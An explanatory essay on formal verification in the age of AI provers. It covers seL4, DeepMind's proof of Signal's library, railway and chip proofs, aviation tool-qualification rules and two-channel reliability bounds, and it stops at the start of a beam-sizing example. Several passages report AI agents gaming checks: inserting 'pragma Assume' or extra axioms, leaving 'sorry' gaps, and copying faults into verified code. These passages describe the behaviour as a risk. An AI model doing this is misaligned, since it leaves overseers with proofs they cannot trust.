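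Here each name stands for a set of behaviours, and ⊆ means "is contained in". Anything true of every behaviour in the abstract specification is therefore true of the C code. For example, if no behaviour in the specification lets a program write to memory it has no right to use, the C code can't let it do so either. The theorem also rules out kernel crashes. The original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct.

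In a programme that began in 2012, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried seL4 on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers installed seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer. A team of professional attackers started with control of one part of the computer's software and tried to reach the rest. They could disrupt that part but could not break out of it.

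The trial tested the separation that the kernel provides between programs. In safety-critical systems, this separation lets engineers run less trusted software beside critical software on one computer. But a flight-control program with a wrong formula would still send wrong commands, even if the kernel worked correctly.

### How much of the proof models can reproduce

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, AutoReal-Prover, on about 200,000 steps from the existing seL4 proofs, each with an explanation. They left out the steps of the test theorems. One test theorem concerns capabilities, the tokens that give a program the right to use something. The theorem is that every capability returned by the function `lookup_extra_caps` has a matching entry in the kernel's table. Given the theorem, the function's definition and an earlier result about going through a list, the model wrote a proof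 that Isabelle accepted.

AutoReal-Prover proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%). The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented at the OSDI conference in 2026, reports up to 77.6% on another seL4 benchmark. Its system uses Isabelle's tools during the search to repair rejected steps, rank the options and prove simple subgoals, whereas AutoReal-Prover writes the whole proof before Isabelle checks it. The two systems were tested on different theorems, so the difference in their scores doesn't measure how much using Isabelle's tools during the search helps.

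People had already written the specifications and stated the theorems, and AutoReal-Prover also received lemmas that people had found. Finding the right intermediate statements is a large part of such a project, so the results don't show that a model could have done half or three-quarters of the original work. The seL4 proofs have also been public for years, so the underlying models may already have seen some of them.

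AutoReal-Prover has only 7 billion parameters, so a company can run it on its own computers. When Isabelle rejects one of its proofs, a person or a stronger model can try instead.

### What a machine-written proof costs

The larger agents of 2026 can write all the proofs in a project. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes how agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark for program verification. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. Cheaper models also proved some of the hardest theorems.

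*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that verifying cryptographic code costs a few dollars per line of Rust. Agents generated about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof. At $5 a line, verifying cryptographic Rust code as long as seL4 would cost about $44,000. This isn't an estimate for seL4 itself, because a kernel written in C handles memory in ways that ordinary Rust forbids. Cryptographic functions also have published standards that engineers can turn into specifications. Model fees were similarly low in Philipp's SPARK project.

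The saving is smaller when a proof needs new ideas. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, reports that computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety check in Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days. He would have expected the work to take five or six months without AI, or four to five times as long. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to devise the new proof strategies.

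Most of these figures leave out the work of deciding what to prove. VeriContest supplies its own specifications, but someone has to write them from scratch for customers' code, and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* leaves open how well its result carries over to that code. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports verifying two libraries in hours, but only once the contracts and a trusted collection of mathematical facts were in place. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool completed a verification project connected with Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, and that a similar task had taken three specialists five months.

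Developers can avoid some of the work of writing specifications by proving a simple property of many programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it fails. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that the code would not fail on any input that met the stated conditions.

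RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports 239 entry points and about 180 million lines of proof, all checked by the prover Rocq. The work uncovered bugs that tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which a fuzz test is unlikely to try. The proofs cover only compiled RISC-V programs that do one thing at a time in a simplified model of Linux. A decoder that never crashed but always produced the wrong picture could pass.

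### From Signal's protocol to its machine code

DeepMind set out to prove a more demanding claim about Signal, that the compiled code keeps messages secret from an attacker. Its system, AlphaProof Code, worked on libsignal, Signal's encryption library. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use the Signal protocol.

The proof covers two parts of the protocol. PQXDH lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys during a conversation. An attacker who steals the current keys should not be able to work out earlier ones, and should lose access once the two phones have exchanged fresh secrets. Changing the keys does not stop an attacker who keeps access to one of the phones from reading everything.

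Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the work in stages:

1. The team defined the scope and wrote instructions for agents that would write specifications, prove theorems or coordinate the others.
2. Agents wrote a model in Lean of the AArch64 processor, covering its instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a program.
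3. People and agents drafted specifications for libsignal's cryptography. The reasoning about the protocol came to about 1.2 million lines of Lean.
4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled instructions behave as the specifications require.

The last stage is four times as long as the one before because machine code is so detailed. Combining two secrets might be one step in a protocol description, but the compiled program does it with many instructions that move bytes between memory and registers. The proof has to show that none of these instructions overwrites data the program still needs.

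According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then audited the finished proof and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri call the work the first formal verification, with or without AI, of the implementation of such a widely used protocol.

Four weeks is not directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that DeepMind did not disclose the cost, and that earlier verification of parts of Signal helped the team work faster. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, traces some of that work to 2023, when the company Cryspen helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH. Even with that earlier work, a proof of several million lines about machine code would have been impractical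 to write by hand.

### Putting two old bugs back

AlphaProof Code found no new vulnerabilities in the code it verified, but it would also have found none if the specification were too weak to exclude anything. To test for this, the researchers made a separate copy of the code and put back two real bugs that Signal had already fixed. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

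This is stronger evidence than a failure to find a proof of security, which may only mean that the proof is too hard. It also shows that the specification rules out some programs. The first cooling-valve specification accepted a program that never opened the valve, so it would have failed this kind of test.

But two bugs are a small sample. A specification that detected only 22% of the bugs that matter would still have about a 5% chance of detecting two chosen at random. Before relying on a specification, engineers could test it with little effort by putting back every serious bug in the product's history. This test could still miss a kind of bug that the product has never had.

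### What each proof takes on trust

Libnanews' *Signal* puts the specifications and the description of the machine at about 26,000 lines, or about 0.4% of the total. Readers of the proof have to trust all of these lines. Lean checks the rest, so the agents can leave it long and hard to read. The trusted base also has parts that can't be counted in lines. The table compares this trusted base with that of seL4's original proof.

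| Layer | seL4, original proof | libsignal | Example of an error that would get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | Isabelle's | Lean's | The checker accepts an invalid step |
| Axioms and assumptions | Rules of logic | Rules of logic, plus assumptions about cryptography | An assumption is false |
| Specification | What each kernel request does | What an attacker must not learn or forge | Nobody stated an important requirement |
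| Model of the language or machine | Meaning of C | AArch64 instructions and Linux | The real processor behaves differently |
| Compiler | Trusted | Not trusted, because the proof is about its output | Correct source becomes wrong machine code |
| Hardware | Trusted | Trusted | A bit flips in memory |
| Code outside the proof | Assembly, start-up code, other programs | Low-level cryptography, the rest of the app | The app copies a message before encrypting it |

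A proof kernel, which is unrelated to an operating-system kernel, is the small part of a prover that checks each logical step. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages. Anyone can check a proof with more than one version, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them, so this layer probably deserves the least worry.

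Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three standard ones. An agent could add a fourth that assumes what the agent was supposed to prove, just as Philipp's agent used `pragma Assume`. It could also leave a gap with the keyword `sorry`, or use a shortcut that relies on the compiler for part of the checking. The command `#print axioms` shows which axioms a theorem depends on, so anyone who runs it can easily catch an added axiom.

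Assumptions about cryptography are harder to remove. Libnanews reports that the proof represents low-level components as contracts, which state what each component does without proving that its code does it. Separate proofs could fill some of these gaps. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, for instance, covers a library for the elliptic-curve arithmetic used in key exchanges. But someone would have to show that both proofs rely on the same contract. Other assumptions are mathematical. PQXDH is designed to keep messages secret even from a quantum computer, but its check of the other party's identity still relies on a problem that is hard only for ordinary computers.

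An error in the processor model could be very small. For example, writing to the lower half of a 64-bit register on an AArch64 processor sets the upper half to zero. If the Lean model left the upper half unchanged, the proof would be about a processor that behaves differently from real ones. Engineers can look for such errors by running the same instructions on the model and on a real chip and comparing the results, but these tests can miss errors in cases they don't cover.

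If a proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. But compiling with a new version of the compiler, or for a phone with a different processor, produces different instructions, which need a new proof. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* instead describes proofs about the Rust source of a library used in Windows. These proofs still depend on the compiler, but they can remain valid when the processor changes.

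Proving software correct does not remove hardware faults. The failure rates in IEC 61508 cover the whole safety function, including the sensor, the processor and the valve. If the hardware fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, the system will fail dangerously at least that often, even with perfect software.

### Bugs in software with proofs

Most known bugs in verified software come from the parts the proof does not cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems in which several computers have to act as one, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were where proved code meets unproved code, such as in the routines that send messages over a network or save data to disk. The study found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered.

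Tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq, also suggest that a good proof holds for the code it covers and that problems arise outside it. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) fed randomly generated programs to several compilers. They found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not then cover, but none in the verified part, although every other compiler they tested had errors in the equivalent code.

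Libcrux's developers wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of their library, which is one of those Kobeissi studied. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), replied with three bugs, two in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM and one in a correctness proof that the documentation presents as complete. The dispute was partly about whether an error in a specification counts as a bug in the code. Someone who installs the library because it is "verified" is unlikely to make that distinction.

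Will Wilson, the head of Antithesis, makes a broader objection. According to Inc. Russia, he said that the company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further faults in the code. He also pointed out that a proof does not protect against failing hardware or user mistakes. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and Inc. Russia does not specify whether the faults were in proved code or next to it. But the results from CompCert and the distributed systems support Wilson's practical point that verified software still needs tests, and the best places to test are the boundaries of the proof.

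### Who writes the specification

Inc. Russia reports a different warning from June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, that developers may get a false sense of security if AI writes the specifications too. Andronick and Klein run Proofcraft, a verification company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, so they have no commercial reason to talk down proofs. When people wrote proofs by hand, they spent years with the specification and had many chances to notice a strange requirement, but an agent that can prove almost anything in an afternoon removes those chances.

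DeepMind's researchers largely agree. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Chaudhuri, speaking to Wired, rejected a future in which AI sets the goals, writes the proofs and so grades its own work. Chaudhuri favours a middle way in which models help draft specifications and experts review them. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as concluding that once proofs are easy to produce, "the hard question is what to prove". They spent most of their effort on specifications.

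Reviewing is easier than writing, but also easier to do badly. At 100 lines an hour, one expert would need about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read the 26,000 trusted lines once. Reading 6.5 million lines at that rate would take more than 30 years. Six and a half weeks is feasible for a library that protects billions of conversations, but the team behind a single factory's control system may not have that much time, or anyone who can read Lean.

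The same tools can also be used to find bugs, which takes less effort and depends less on the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a piece of software in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs because writing a formal description forces a model to spell out its assumptions. It doesn't show that the software is correct, since the same model chose the description and the properties to prove.

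Inc. Russia reports that Apple has successfully used formal verification on its cryptographic library but has to be cautious about updating it because the audits take so long. Agents that can repair a proof overnight would remove much of that delay. But if an update changes what the software is supposed to do, someone has to read the specification again.

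## Railways, chips and aircraft: when a proof counts as safety evidence

Paris opened a driverless metro line in October 1998 with safety software that engineers had proved correct, more than ten years before the seL4 team finished its proof. Chip makers had turned to proof a few years before the Paris line opened, after an expensive mistake at Intel. Aviation authorities have had written rules since 2011 on when a proof can replace tests. Those rules also determine how a manufacturer could use code from a language model on an aircraft.

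### Paris metro line 14

The safety software of line 14 keeps trains from colliding. Engineers at Matra Transport wrote it with the B method, which the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial had developed in the 1980s. An engineer using B starts with an abstract machine, which has variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, a statement that must hold before and after every operation. A much simplified machine for a railway might look like this:

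- **Variable:** `at`, which gives the track section of each train.
- **Invariant:** no two trains are in the same section.
- **Operation:** `move(t, s)`, allowed only if section s is empty, puts train t in section s.

The B tools turn this into a proof obligation: if no two trains share a section and s is empty, then no two trains share a section after t moves to s. This is true, but if the engineer forgets to require that s is empty, the obligation becomes false and the proof fails.

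The engineer then refines the machine toward real code. The next version might use an array, `occupied`, with a true or false entry for each section. A linking rule requires `occupied(s)` to be true exactly when some train is in s. If the code for `move` marks the old section as free but forgets to mark the new one as occupied, the linking rule no longer holds, and the prover rejects the step. The seL4 proof has similar layers, but engineers using B prove each layer as they build it. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) describes the final layer as a restricted version of B that has no sets or quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). A program translates this into an ordinary programming language, which was Ada for line 14.

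*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that the project had more than 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of Ada. By Abrial's figures, it produced 27,800 proof obligations. People had to help the prover with 8.1% of them, which took 7.1 person-months. Testers then found no bugs in functional tests, integration tests or trials on the line, and none had appeared in service. *Safe and Reliable Metro Platform Screen Doors* (2023) adds that the safety software was still at version 1.0 in 2007.

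Both accounts come from ClearSy, which develops the main B tools and so has an interest in making B look good. The result is still remarkable, because even at one fault per 1,000 lines, a low rate for ordinary software entering tests, the code would have contained 86 faults.

The proof did not cover the compiler or the processor, so Matra used a separate technique for these, the Vital Coded Processor, which attaches a check code to every value. In a simple version, the computer stores each number multiplied by 97. It stores 5 and 7 as 485 and 679, and their sum, 1,164, is 97 × 12. Flipping any single bit of 1,164 gives a number that is not a multiple of 97, so the computer can detect the fault and stop the train. The real code is more elaborate and also catches errors such as using the wrong variable.

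### Where the effort went on later lines

The System Safety mailing list's *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* gives numbers for two later projects, and *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* describes a third, Alstom's Urbalis 400.

| Project | Lines of Ada | Proof obligations | Share that needed a person | Person-months on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris line 14 | 86,000 | 27,800 | 8.1% | 7.1 |
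| Charles de Gaulle airport shuttle | 158,000 | 43,610 | 3.3% | 4.6 |
| Alstom Urbalis 400 | over 300,000 | 23,000 | 17% | not published |

On the first two projects, each person worked through about 315 proof obligations a month. The shuttle's proofs took less time because people had to help the prover less often, not because they worked faster.

Interactive proof was a small part of the work anyway. For New York's Canarsie line, according to figures on the System Safety mailing list, writing the requirements formally took 28 person-months, and refinement, interactive proof and functional tests took nine each. About half the work was therefore deciding exactly what the software had to do, and a language model that did all the interactive proof would have saved about a sixth of the 55 person-months.

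Alstom's engineers also gave the prover 3,000 extra mathematical rules. It could prove 85% of these itself, which left about 450 for people to prove. Each added rule is part of the trusted base until someone proves it, because a false rule would let the prover accept false obligations.

A correct program can still use incorrect data about the line, so railway companies also use B for data validation, as Leuschel describes. Engineers write rules that the data must obey, and a tool called ProB checks the data against them. A rule could catch a signal placed beyond the end of its track, but it would probably miss one recorded 20 metres from its true position.

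### Intel's division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. After public protest, Intel offered to replace the chip for anyone who asked and took a charge of $475 million.

The Pentium did long division in base 4. At each step, it chose a quotient digit q between −2 and 2, and calculated a new remainder r′ from the old remainder r and the divisor d:

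r′ = 4r − qd

A slightly wrong digit does no harm, because later digits can make up for it. But they can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3 of a unit in the current place. The division can therefore finish correctly only if every remainder satisfies

|r| ≤ (2/3)d

The processor looked up each digit of the quotient in a table, using the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor. Five of the 1,066 entries should have been 2 but were 0. Suppose the divisor d is 1 and the remainder r is 0.65. The correct digit, 2, leaves a new remainder of 4 × 0.65 − 2 = 0.6, which is within the limit. The digit 0 leaves 2.6, which is too large for later digits to correct.

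Intel estimated that one in nine billion random divisions would give a wrong result. If a simulation of the unfinished chip ran one division per second, testers would have waited an average of 285 years for the first error. A proof takes the inequality as an invariant and must show, for each table entry, that the digit keeps the next remainder within the limit. About a thousand small proof obligations then cover roughly 2 × 10³¹ pairs of double-precision fractions, and those for the five bad entries fail immediately.

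Researchers soon published proofs of division circuits like this one, and AMD had the division routine of its K5 processor proved with the ACL2 prover. Intel's engineers reported in 2009 that they had used proof as the main check on the Core i7's execution cluster, which carries out each basic instruction. They dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster entirely. The work took about 20 person-years, the same as the seL4 proof.

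### AI tools for chip verification

Chip engineers now write many requirements as assertions, short statements about signals that a model checker can test against the design. This one requires the circuit to grant every request within three clock cycles:

```
req |-> ##[1:3] gnt
```

Writing good assertions takes specialists a long time, so design-software companies such as Synopsys and Cadence sell AI tools that draft assertions from a written specification, run the checks and help engineers interpret the failures. Harmonic has extended Aristotle, the system that rebuilt the fusion laboratory's control code, to circuit designs written in Verilog.

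In an early experiment in 2023, Marcelo Orenes-Vera and colleagues at Princeton had GPT-4 write assertions for an open-source processor core, and these exposed a bug that earlier verification work had missed. The model had read the faulty design but did not copy the fault into its assertions. A model may copy such a fault, however, as the agent that translated the drone service into SPARK did.

An assertion can also pass because the situation it covers never arises. The one above is true of any circuit that never makes a request. Chip-checking tools have long warned engineers about such empty passes, and FORGE's developers had to learn to catch them in their own templates. No tool would warn about a limit of 30 cycles if the written specification required three, because 30 is also a meaningful requirement.

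### Why proof paid in these industries

Engineers can state requirements for railways and chips exactly, because a track section is either occupied or free and a bit is either 0 or 1. They don't first have to settle how well a model matches the physical world. The requirements also change very little. Two trains must never share a section, and since 1985 an IEEE standard has fixed the correct result of every division to the last bit. Companies can therefore reuse their specifications. Siemens adapted the line 14 product for many other metro lines, which spread the original effort over all of them.

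Late corrections are also expensive. Nobody can rewire a chip after selling it, and a metro operator has to repeat much of the safety approval after changing its software. If a person-year costs $250,000, the 20 person-years spent on the Core i7 proof cost about $5 million, roughly 1% of the charge Intel took for the Pentium recall. At that price, a proof pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a similarly expensive recall by just over one percentage point.

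Language models change this last calculation most. When a proof costs a few dollars per line, it becomes worth using to prevent much less expensive mistakes. Cheap proofs help less when a product's requirements change every month, because people have to reconsider the specification each time.

### Software levels in aviation

Airliner manufacturers follow DO-178C, an industry standard for software on board aircraft. It has five levels, which correspond to the five classes of failure in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), from catastrophic to no effect on safety. The levels set how much work, divided into objectives, developers must do to find errors. Unlike the integrity levels in IEC 61508, they don't set a failure rate for the software.

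| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, with evidence that it can change the decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

For the decision `a and (b or c)`, level A requires tests of at least four of the eight possible combinations. This coverage requirement measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, not whether the code is right. The cooling-valve program with the typing error has a single condition, `x > 110`. The inputs 50 and 200 satisfy even the level A measure, but the program handles both correctly, so these tests miss the error. DO-178C also calls for tests at boundary values, which would probably find it, but few real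 programs have boundaries this easy to see.

### When a proof can replace tests

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, allows manufacturers to use formal analysis to meet many of that standard's objectives. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning. The manufacturer must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The manufacturer must also justify every assumption, such as the assumption that a sensor never reports a value above 500.

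Replacing tests requires more. Tests run the compiled program, so a proof about source code counts only if the manufacturer also shows that compiling preserves what was proved. The alternative is to prove the property of the machine code directly, as DeepMind did for Signal. Without tests, there is also no measurement of how much code they exercised. The manufacturer has to show four other things instead:

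- The analysis covers each requirement completely.
- The requirements are complete, so that they determine the right output for every permitted input.
- Data flows through the program only in the ways the design intends.
- The program contains no code without a purpose.

The second of these would have exposed the gap in the cooling valve's first contract, which allowed any output from 0 to 100. A reviewer asking for a complete set of requirements would have sent the contract back.

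DO-333 still requires some tests on the real hardware, but within that limit the approach works in practice. Airbus had already used proofs instead of unit tests, which check one routine at a time, for some of the most critical software on the A380.

### When a tool needs qualification

If a manufacturer uses a prover in place of tests, DO-178C requires it to qualify the prover unless somebody verifies the prover's output. The same rule applies to any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required step. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it does what its users rely on it to do. DO-330 defines five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

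| What the tool does | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks for errors, and justifies skipping some other step as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks for errors | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The first row differs from the others because a code generator can put an error into the aircraft, while a checker can only fail to detect one that is already there.

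A language model that writes flight software falls in the first row. To qualify it at TQL-1, its developer would have to build it roughly as rigorously as level A software, tracing each part to a requirement. According to the FAA's roadmap, this fails for learned systems because a neural network's weights aren't derived from requirements and so can't be traced to them.

But the rule applies only to output that nobody verifies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies the same principle to AI tools in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. Tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on an output without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

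A manufacturer could therefore let an unqualified model write level A code and check the code with a prover qualified at TQL-4 or TQL-5. Qualifying the prover would take much less work than qualifying the model, and the manufacturer could change models without repeating the qualification. But the model's output must be "fully" verified, and a prover verifies only some of it.

| What the model writes | What can verify it | What could still get through |
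|---|---|---|
| Code | A qualified prover, against the contract | Slow code, or anything else the contract leaves out |
| Loop invariants and other proof steps | The same prover | Nothing, if the setup blocks tricks such as `pragma Assume` |
| The contract itself | A person, against the written requirements | A misreading that the reviewer overlooks |
| Expected test results | A person or an independent source | The same misreading in the test and the code |
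| A review that replaces a human review | Nothing further | Any error the model misses |

If a model writes 1,000 contracts and gets ten wrong, and a human reviewer catches nine of those, the prover will still accept code that meets the tenth. The manufacturer then has a valid proof for code that does the wrong thing. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the contracts, even if the model made far more mistakes in the code.

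In the last row, the model is itself a checking tool and would need qualification at TQL-5 or stricter. The manufacturer would have to define which errors the model finds and show that it finds them. No experiment on self-critique comes close to supporting such a claim, so a model's review of its own work earns no credit. Engineers can still use it freely to catch mistakes early, without approval, as long as every required check still follows.

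### What EASA and the FAA have decided so far

Most of EASA's work on AI concerns systems that operate in aviation, such as cockpit assistants. The agency published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance, widened to cover reinforcement learning and systems that work with little or no human involvement.

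Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "AI-based tools" as a separate line of work for 2024 to 2027. For now, the September conference paper gives the clearest indication of EASA's approach to the use of AI in development, but it is a non-binding discussion paper. Developers are already building such tools. One finalist in an EASA competition that month was a system to help engineers work through certification requirements.

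The FAA's roadmap makes companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance, "regardless of how those artifacts are created". It gives high priority to research on language models that write software, test it and trace requirements. The FAA thinks such models might eventually do this work more reliably than people, but warns that they can invent material. It planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose early any use of AI in their systems or in preparing documents.

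*BWB and AI*, a 2026 blog post from the consultancy JDA Solutions, found no FAA rule or advisory circular on aircraft designed with AI. The consultancy expects the FAA to judge the resulting design under existing safety rules. That fits the roadmap, though a blog post is weak evidence of the FAA's intentions.

More specific standards are on the way. ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists two in its workshop slides, *AI-based Tooling* (2026). ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for AI, is planned for publication at the end of 2026. ISO 22440, a draft international standard, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until such rules apply, the safest course for a manufacturer is to treat the model as untrusted and verify everything it produces.

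### A reliable channel and a possibly perfect one

The aviation rules accept proof as evidence but do not turn it into a failure rate. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to get a failure rate from proof for systems with two channels, either of which can make the plant safe. The idea grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults. A much simpler hard-wired system backed it up.

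Channel A is the complex one and channel B is the simple one. The probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand is its pfd (probability of failure on demand), which engineers can estimate by testing. B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail dangerously. The probability that B is not perfect is its pnp.

The plant is in danger only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so danger requires A to fail and B to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. If the two probabilities are known, learning that B is imperfect therefore doesn't change the chance that A fails on this particular demand. The probabilities can be multiplied:

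probability of system failure per demand ≤ pfd × pnp

With a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and a pnp of 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁶, or one failure in a million demands. Showing this at 99% confidence by testing the whole system would take 4.6 million demands without a failure. Showing a pfd of 10⁻⁴ for channel A would take only 46,000.

The same multiplication would be wrong for two ordinary channels, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson found.

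### What the bound assumes

The calculation covers only design faults, and it requires the two channels to share almost nothing. The channels could still have a common weakness, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add C, the probability of a fault that defeats both channels, which makes the bound approximately C + pfd × pnp. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value for C.

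| Common faults (C) | pfd of channel A | pnp of channel B | Bound for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |

The second row is Littlewood and Rushby's own example. Including C raises the bound from one in a million to 11 in a million. Reducing the pnp of channel B from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ then barely lowers the bound.

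An incident in February 2005 illustrates such a common fault. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two fuel computers controlled the pumps, and the "healthiest" one was supposed to send the commands, but it had a fault that kept it from sending anything. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but another computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea of what "healthy" should mean. A proof that each program met its requirements could have succeeded, because the mistake was in the requirements.

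The bound also assumes that engineers know the pfd and the pnp, but they only have beliefs about them, and bad news about one channel may make them doubt the other. A later method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo works even if these beliefs are not independent. It multiplies the limits claimed for the pfd and the pnp, and adds the doubts about each claim. For example, an assessor who is 95% sure that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that the pnp is below 10⁻² can be at least 85% sure that the system fails less than once in a million demands.

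### How hard it is to justify one in a hundred

A pnp of 10⁻² means that if engineers built 100 such channels with the same care, about one would contain a dangerous design fault. To support this figure from experience at 95% confidence, they would need about 300 comparable channels, all faultless. More than 100 metros use Alstom's Urbalis 400, but they run versions of one product, so as evidence they are much closer to one example than to 100.

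The number therefore has to come mainly from judgment about the proof, the tests and the simplicity of the design. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody had experience of assessing them. A valid proof is not enough, because the specification may be wrong. The errors that Kobeissi found in the specifications of verified cryptographic libraries suggest that even 10⁻² can be optimistic, including when specialists do the work. However, those libraries are far more complex than a channel that only decides whether to shut down a reactor.

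A single dangerous fault also invalidates the claim, so the bound no longer applies, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel instead of repairing it. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replace perfection with the more believable claim that a channel is "quasi-perfect", meaning that its chance of failing during its whole life is negligible.

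The design suits software written by language models quite well. A model could write the complex channel, since tests measure its pfd the same way whoever wrote it. Each new version would need another 46,000 demands without a failure, which might discourage frequent updates. Engineers would keep the second channel small, write its specification themselves and have a prover check the code. If the same model interpreted the safety requirements for both channels, a single misreading could make both fail, and C might be much larger than 10⁻⁵.

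A second channel also has a drawback that the bound doesn't account for. Either channel can shut the plant down, so a fault in B can stop it when nothing is wrong. At a power station, an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money. On an aircraft, switching off a working system can be dangerous, so engineers also have to show that the simple channel won't do this.

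## Structural and mechanical design calculations

Railway and chip engineers can prove so much because their requirements concern things people define exactly. A structural engineer starts from a drawing, a site and an estimate of the loads, and uses equations that only approximate how a building behaves. Language models can now read a description of a structure, set up the analysis and choose the size of each part. Their arithmetic is usually right, and the more dangerous mistakes come earlier, when a model misreads the problem or gives the analysis software the wrong structure.

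### A beam with the wrong span

Take a steel beam that rests on a support at each end and carries 10 kN, about the weight of a tonne, on every metre of its length. The sag in the middle is

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

Here w is the load per metre, L is the span, E is the stiffness of the steel (210 GPa) and I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending (8,356 cm⁴). A common rule limits the sag to the span divided by 250. Suppose the drawing shows a span of 9 m, but the model reads the 6 m marked on the next bay.

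| | As the model read it | True beam |
|---|---|---|
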